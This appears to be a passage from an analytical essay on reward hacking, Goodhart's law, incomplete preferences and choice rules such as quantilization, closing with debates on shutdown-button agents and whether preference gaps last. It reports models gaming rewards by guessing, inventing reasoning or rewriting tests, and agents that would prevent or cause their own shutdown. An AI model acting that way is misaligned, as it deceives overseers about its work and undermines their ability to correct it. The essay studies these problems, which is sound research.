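Sahoo and colleagues' explanation has problems too. They think a high β makes the model's answers less varied, which makes the reward models easier to exploit. But the three versions gave almost equally varied answers before the second stage, and according to the paper's own proof, variety increases with β.

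Developers often train reasoning models on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is correct or code passes its tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) argues that these rewards are still proxies. A check of the final answer doesn't cover how the model reached it, so a model can still get the reward by guessing, inventing its reasoning or, when it has access to the tests, rewriting them.

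People prefer an honest solution to one that games the tests, but the checker gives both the same reward, so the gap is in the reward rather than in people's values. In KL-penalized training, the original model then determines how often each kind of solution appears. The optimal policy multiplies the original model's probability of every passing solution by the same factor, so passing solutions keep the proportions they had before training.

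Suppose the original model solves a programming task honestly 10% of the time, games the tests 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches one that always passes and games the tests one time in eleven. At β = 0, every mixture of honest and dishonest passes earns the same reward, so incidental details of training determine which mixture the model learns.

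Developers don't always use this penalty. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs. Sahoo and colleagues kept one for their reasoning model, but measured distance from the version they had already trained on human comparisons, so any bad behavior learned in that earlier stage becomes part of the default.

### Do trained systems maximize anything?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a trained model almost never achieves the best possible value of its objective. A model of limited size can't represent the ideal behaviour exactly, its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training ends before it finds the best fit even to that sample.

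Someone could conclude that the argument about silence doesn't apply to trained models, because they have many learned tendencies, such as writing lists or checking their arithmetic, and follow whichever ones the situation triggers. A model that tends to write lists isn't necessarily searching for the answer with the most lists. Eisenstein and colleagues' results are compatible with this view, since lists appeared in only about half of the answers. If a system never searches for the extremes of any ranking, it may rarely reach the outcomes on which completions of the partial ordering differ most.

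Maier and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think that a mismatch between the intended goal and the actual behaviour is inevitable, and that strong optimization will probably turn it into a serious failure. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned a high reward, whether or not the model represents that reward as a goal. The small model that Kwa and colleagues rewarded for the word "the" ended up writing little else, which can be explained without assuming that it was trying to maximize anything. In best-of-n, a program selects the highest-scoring answer, whatever kind of system wrote it.

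The three claims are about the results of selection, so they apply even to systems without goals, and the tendencies view is less reassuring than it looks. A model that has learned to propose many plans and score each one performs a search whenever a user asks for one, even if it has no goal of its own. But the view is right that an objection to maximizers doesn't apply equally to every trained system. A model that answers once, from learned tendencies, applies no new selection when it answers, and its training may have moved it only a few nats.

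Maier and colleagues call for a limit on how strongly developers optimize general-purpose systems. They argue that nobody can locate the point of failure in advance, and that without a mathematical description of the mismatch, nobody can tell whether it is the kind that ends in collapse. The second argument doesn't show that collapse is likely, and in Karwowski and colleagues' environments, about four in five cases showed no fall.

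The first point applies more strongly to real systems than to experimental ones. Gao and colleagues could predict the curve well beyond their data, but they had a gold model to measure it with. Developers who rely on human judgement have no such measure, and where human values don't rank the outcomes, there is no single curve to predict.

Giving a system more time or more candidates to consider would help test the two views. If it mostly follows habits, its final choices should change little. If it searches, their scores should keep rising on whatever measure it uses. Other reward models trained on the same comparisons could show whether the share lost also grows.

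## Choice rules that use the whole ordering

An optimizer can use every function in U at once instead of choosing one completion to maximize, and there are several rules for doing so. The village council example is a simple test of these rules. The council builds 20,000 homes, the most it can, if it maximizes u, but only 5,000 if it maximizes v, which takes account of crowding. Both functions are zero when the council builds nothing, so the values in the table are also gains or losses relative to that default.

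| Rule | Homes (thousands) | u | v | What the rule needs besides U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the average of u and v | 10 | 10 | 0 | a common scale |
| Maximize the smallest gain over the default | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | a common scale and a default |
| Accept any unanimous improvement | between 0 and 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 2.5 | a default |
| Choose any undominated plan | 5 to 20 | 5 to 20 | −20 to 2.5 | nothing |

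### Averages and worst cases

Averaging gives every function some influence, but how much depends on units that the ordering doesn't fix. The council could rescale the functions first, in more than one reasonable way. If each function's best available gain over the default counts as 1, the average peaks at about 5,600 homes. If the difference between each function's values for its worst and best available plans counts as 1, the average peaks at about 10,600 homes, which scores lower on v than building nothing. Both methods treat u and v alike, and the ordering gives no reason to prefer either.

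The average also depends on which functions someone happens to include. For plans without risk, the village ordering ranks two plans only when their sizes add up to 10,000 homes or less, and it then ranks the larger one higher. The function x² ranks all of those pairs the same way. Adding it to the average with equal weight moves the best plan from 10,000 homes to 20,000, although the ordering hasn't changed.

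Maximizing the smallest gain is more cautious. Whatever the council builds, v gives the lower number, so the rule amounts to maximizing v alone. This result also depends on the scale. If the council divides u by ten, maximizing the smallest gain means building 9,000 homes.

A version that doesn't depend on units minimizes the largest share lost. It leads to 8,750 homes, where the share lost is 0.56 under both functions. Staying with the default gives a share lost of 1 under every function, so this version never does worse than the default, and claim 3 is false for it. But the result depends on plans that the council doesn't choose. If the council could build 100,000 homes, the best possible gain under u would be five times as large, and the rule would lead to 9,750 homes and a share lost of 0.90. Claim 2 is therefore still true.

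One extreme function can determine what a worst-case rule selects. Suppose residents withdrew some of their verdicts, so that the function x − x² became admissible. Crowding is ten times as harmful under this function as under v. The rule would then select 500 homes, where the smallest gain is largest. If −x also became admissible, the council would build nothing, no matter how many other functions showed a gain from building.

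Economists use a similar rule when they don't know the probabilities of events. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for people who judge each bet by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions. Bewley (2002) points out in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* that such preferences are complete. Worst-case rules and averages both fill the gaps in the ordering by giving every option a single number, though they use all of U to do it.

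### Staying with the default

Bewley's theory, which he first circulated in 1986, leaves some options unranked. It uses a set of probability distributions instead of a set of utility functions, and a person prefers one bet to another only if the first has a higher expected value under every distribution. Bewley also assumes what he calls inertia, meaning that people keep to the status quo unless they prefer the alternative. In the village, this means accepting only options that are strictly better than the default under every function, which rules out building exactly 10,000 homes because that ties with the default under v.

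He thinks inertia explains why people who disagree seldom bet. Suppose one person puts the probability of rain between 40% and 60%, and another puts it between 30% and 50%. They disagree, but they won't bet with each other, because neither one's lowest probability is above the other's highest. He also says inertia prevents exploitation through a series of trades. The woman who holds the offer of law with the raise would not exchange it for the clarinet, so nobody could then move her to law without the raise.

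Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. He accepts that choosing a plan unranked against the starting position would be equally rational. Someone who wants an optimizer to follow the inertia rule therefore needs a reason other than rationality, such as protecting people who hold any of the views in U.

The rule does provide that protection. Claim 3 is false for it by definition, and searching more options can only add unanimous improvements. But these are hard to find when U is wide. Suppose each function ranks half of the options above the default, independently of the other functions. With 10 functions, about one option in 1,000 is a unanimous improvement, so a search of a million options will find nearly 1,000. With 30 functions, only about one in a billion is, and the same search will almost certainly find none. The optimizer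 then does nothing, even if some option scores far above the default on 29 of the 30 functions.

Whoever sets the default also has great influence. If an earlier council had already authorized 15,000 homes, inertia would keep that plan because cutting it would lower u, even though its value under v is −7.5. The order of proposals matters too. Starting from nothing, the council would accept a first proposal for 9,000 homes and then refuse to reduce it, or accept a first proposal for 5,000 and then refuse to expand it.

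Unanimity alone also permits wasteful plans. Building 1,000 homes is better than building none, but building 5,000 would be better still under both functions. The council can avoid this by also requiring an undominated plan, which leaves the plans from 5,000 to 10,000 homes. If there are finitely many options and any of them is a unanimous improvement, such a plan exists, because the council can keep moving to a better plan until there is no better one.

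Choosing any undominated plan gives very little protection without the comparison to the default. Two-thirds of the range from 5,000 to 20,000 homes is worse than the default under v, and a plan drawn uniformly at random from that range scores −5 under v on average. The rule prevents waste, but claims 2 and 3 still hold.

None of these rules protects the village if every function in U is wrong. Suppose its water supply fails if more than 3,000 new homes are built, and neither u nor v accounts for this. Averaging and the worst-case rule both select plans that exceed this limit, unanimity allows the council to exceed it, and every undominated plan exceeds it. Asking residents more questions might shrink U, but it can't add back a function that is already excluded.

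### Quantilization

Quantilization limits how far an optimizer can move from a trusted starting point, so it gives some protection even against harms nobody has thought of. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over options, such as how likely a person would be to choose each one. It ranks the options by a utility function and draws one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it approaches maximizing.

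Drawing from the top tenth makes each option in that tenth ten times as likely as before and rules out the rest. The expected cost is therefore at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution, whatever costs the options carry. For the top fraction q, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the limit as 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost, and adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this limit. All the cost might lie in a single option, so a strategy that meets the limit in every case can't make any option more than 1/q times as likely as before. It gets the highest expected utility under that restriction by making the top options as likely as allowed.

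A quantilizer still ranks options by one function, so someone has to choose a completion of the partial ordering. But the limit on losses holds under every other admissible function and under functions outside U.

In the village, the result depends mostly on the base distribution. The next table shows what happens when the council uses q = 0.1 and ranks plans by u.

| Base distribution | Top tenth (thousands of homes) | Average u | Average v | Chance of exceeding 10,000 homes |
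|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 20 | 18 to 20 | 19 | −17.1 | certain |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 2.3 and above | 3.3 | 2.1 | about 1 in 2,200 |

Under the uniform distribution, half of the plans are worse than the default under v, so limiting expected loss to ten times that distribution's own gives no protection. Under the exponential distribution, plans above 10,000 homes are so rare that making them ten times as likely has little effect. The quantilizer gets most of v's best possible gain of 2.5, but it gives up most of the gain of 20 available under u.

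The average v also depends on q. With the exponential distribution, it is highest when q is about 0.02 and negative when q is below about 0.00014, so a quantilizer with a small enough q makes the village worse off under v even with a good base distribution.

Suppose again that the water supply fails above 3,000 homes. A plan drawn from the exponential distribution exceeds 3,000 homes about 5% of the time, and the quantilizer's plan does so about 50% of the time. The bound on expected harm therefore holds even for a danger that nobody included, but it allows a tenfold increase, which can turn a small risk into a large one.

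The guarantee needs a further condition. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an option's true value into an explicit part that the designer wrote down and a hidden part. If the hidden part never adds value and lowers it by at most k on average under the base distribution, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average explicit value minus k/q. If v is the true value in the village and u the explicit part, the hidden part is −0.1x². Under the exponential distribution, k is 0.2 and the guarantee is 3.3 − 2 = 1.3, below the actual average of 2.1. Under the uniform distribution, the guarantee is about −114.

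If the hidden part can add value without limit, this guarantee disappears. Large hidden gains may offset large hidden losses in the base distribution, so its average looks harmless. The quantilizer might then drop the options with the gains and make those with the losses 1/q times as likely. Carey shows that when the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only imitation guarantees anything. *When to use quantilization* treats this as the right model for a fully general autonomous system, because such a system's actions can have complicated effects far into the future. Quantilization is more promising for narrow tasks in which doing slightly better than a person is enough.

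Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards:

- A car had to climb out of a valley, but its reward was for being far to the right.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its reward was for leaning forward.
- A pinball player earned points for trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

Systems that maximized the explicit reward gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved better true results than those systems. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the car and pinball tasks, and only the one with q = 0.01 did much better in the hopping task. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore overstated. The theoretical guarantee applied only in the pinball task, but the quantilizers there learned from a limited sample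 of demonstrations and only approximated the ideal rule.

Repeated decisions can weaken the protection. Suppose the council quantilizes its building plan every year for ten years with q = 0.1, and the water supply fails only if all ten plans are among the largest tenth. Ten independent draws from the base distribution would cause this failure once in ten billion decades on average, but the quantilizer causes it every decade. If the harm from each year adds up, the expected total is still at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions under an independence assumption of this kind. The council could also quantilize over whole ten-year programmes, which restores the original limit but gives it less control over each year's plan.

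An old objection to systems that aim for merely good results is that they might build a maximizer to get them. A quantilizer partly avoids this problem because it is at most 1/q times as likely to build a maximizer as a system that samples directly from the base distribution. That helps only if the people or systems behind the base distribution would rarely build one.

### AI systems that recognize gaps

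Most of these rules require knowing where the admissible functions disagree. An AI agent with a single score has no record of this. Wang argues that listing the undominated options doesn't reveal it either if options are compared on separate objectives. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both undominated when pleasure is one of the objectives, but nobody would find choosing between them hard. Such a list also can't distinguish equal options from unranked ones.

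A system that used U would avoid both problems. Each admissible function rates an outcome as a whole, so all of them would favour preventing the Holocaust, and equal options would tie under every function. Wang explores using an ensemble to let AI agents identify hard choices. The reward-model experiments suggest this would be difficult in practice, because its members can disagree because of noise or agree because they make the same errors.

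Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give a different reason to allow for gaps. In their model, a robot learns what a human wants from her choices. It can then act, do nothing, or let her decide whether to allow the action or switch the robot off. They prove that the robot always accepts supervision by a fully rational human. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot accepts supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about her utility function.

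If law and the clarinet are unranked for her, she may choose law one day and the clarinet the next. To a robot that assumes her preferences are complete, the reversal looks like a mistake, which makes her seem less worth deferring to. Benavoli and colleagues point out that language model developers usually collect preference data under the same assumption, because annotators can't say that two answers are incomparable. They conclude that AI systems should not assume that human preferences are complete.

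Other researchers want the AI system's own preferences to have gaps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley studies how to build a useful agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its own shutdown button. As Benavoli and colleagues recount, he proved that an agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause it if it prefers the button pressed. He also showed that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. He proposes an agent that leaves the relevant outcomes unranked. If the agent instead valued them equally, a small benefit from keeping the button unpressed would make it prefer that outcome, whereas unranked outcomes would stay unranked.

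Benavoli and colleagues prefer to give obeying a shutdown instruction strict priority over the task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. Their ordering therefore ranks options that Thornley wants to leave unranked.

### Would the gaps last?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them. In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and trade it for another only if neither objects. The friends' utilities for three toppings are as follows.

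| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is unranked against both. In a simplified version of the example, they start with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability one half. If they have mushroom, they get one offer of anchovy, and if they have anchovy, they get one offer of pepperoni. They have four possible policies:

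| Policy | Result | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | half mushroom, half anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept both trades | half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |
| Accept only anchovy | always anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Accept only pepperoni | half mushroom, half pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |

If each friend vetoes trades he dislikes, they refuse both, just as they would if they applied inertia to each trade separately. But accepting both would be better for each of them on average, so they would agree beforehand that John won't veto anchovy and David won't veto pepperoni. If pepperoni were offered more often than anchovy, David could give up his veto only some of the time, so that the pair got anchovy as often as before. Together they then act on a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

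Wentworth and Lorell think this generalizes. Whenever B is better than A and some third option is unranked against both, an agent can commit itself, at random if necessary, so that it sometimes gets B where it would have gotten A. An agent with no gaps of this kind already behaves as if it had one utility function. Gaps would therefore tend to disappear, along with any safety that depends on them. They present the argument as a sketch and acknowledge that it assumes the parties have the same beliefs about future offers. One commenter added that it needs repeated and reversible trades. For example, two people who both want to live can't make such a bargain if only one can survive.

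In the comments, Thornley replied that an agent can avoid the loss without filling the gaps in its preferences. Under his "Caprice Rule", the agent never makes a sequence of trades if another available sequence is better according to the ordering, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If the agent holds mushroom and knows that it could exchange anchovy for pepperoni later, it won't end up with mushroom. An agent that doesn't foresee the later offer may lose out, but it won't know that it did, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

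Wentworth objected that real agents can look ahead without knowing which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that the agent can treat each choice as a lottery over what it will probably end up with, and avoid any lottery that is worse than another.

The simplified pizza example shows that the timing of this comparison matters. Once the friends have a mushroom pizza, they may refuse to trade it for anchovy, since that trade leads to nothing better, and once they have anchovy, they may also refuse pepperoni. They can see that refusing both trades is worse only by comparing whole policies before they know which pizza they will get. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule must therefore apply it to whole policies and keep to its plan, which is close to the commitment that Wentworth and Lorell describe. Similarly, in one version of his theory, Bewley applies inertia to a lifetime plan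 that must itself be undominated.

It is also disputed whether refusing both trades is a mistake. Whichever pizza the friends start with, refusing never leaves them with a topping that the ordering ranks below the one they would have got by accepting. A principle called Statewise Maximality therefore permits refusing. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject this principle in such cases and defend a rival, Stochastic Dominance, which requires a person to prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better final outcomes. Accepting both trades gives a half chance of anchovy, as refusing does, but replaces a half chance of mushroom with a half chance of pepperoni. The rule that defines the ordering from U also favors accepting, because it compares expected utilities and accepting raises both friends' averages.

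*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives theorems supporting the view that agents with gaps can avoid dominated strategies. A commenter objected that its proposal just fills the gaps at the start. The pizza example partly supports the objection. Each of the three undominated policies fits some complete ranking of the toppings, but refusing both trades fits none, because it treats mushroom as better than anchovy and anchovy as better than pepperoni. Once the friends commit to an undominated policy, they act as if they were maximizing one complete ranking, at least for these trades. Thornley conceded less about the Caprice Rule. He said that its choices do fill gaps over time, but that the preferences become complete only after the agent has faced a wide enough range of options, which may never happen.

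Training could fill gaps in an agent's preferences even if the agent would never fill them itself. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process might shape a short-sighted agent so that it does well over many trades. Thornley accepts that this could happen, but thinks the benefit depends on which trades the agent is likely to be offered. Suppose half the time choosing A means missing an improved version of A, and half the time choosing B means missing an improved version of B. Training the agent always to choose A, or always to choose B, leaves it with the same 50% chance of missing an improvement. He therefore thinks developers could deliberately train agents to keep their gaps, though he was still unsure whether current training methods would allow it.
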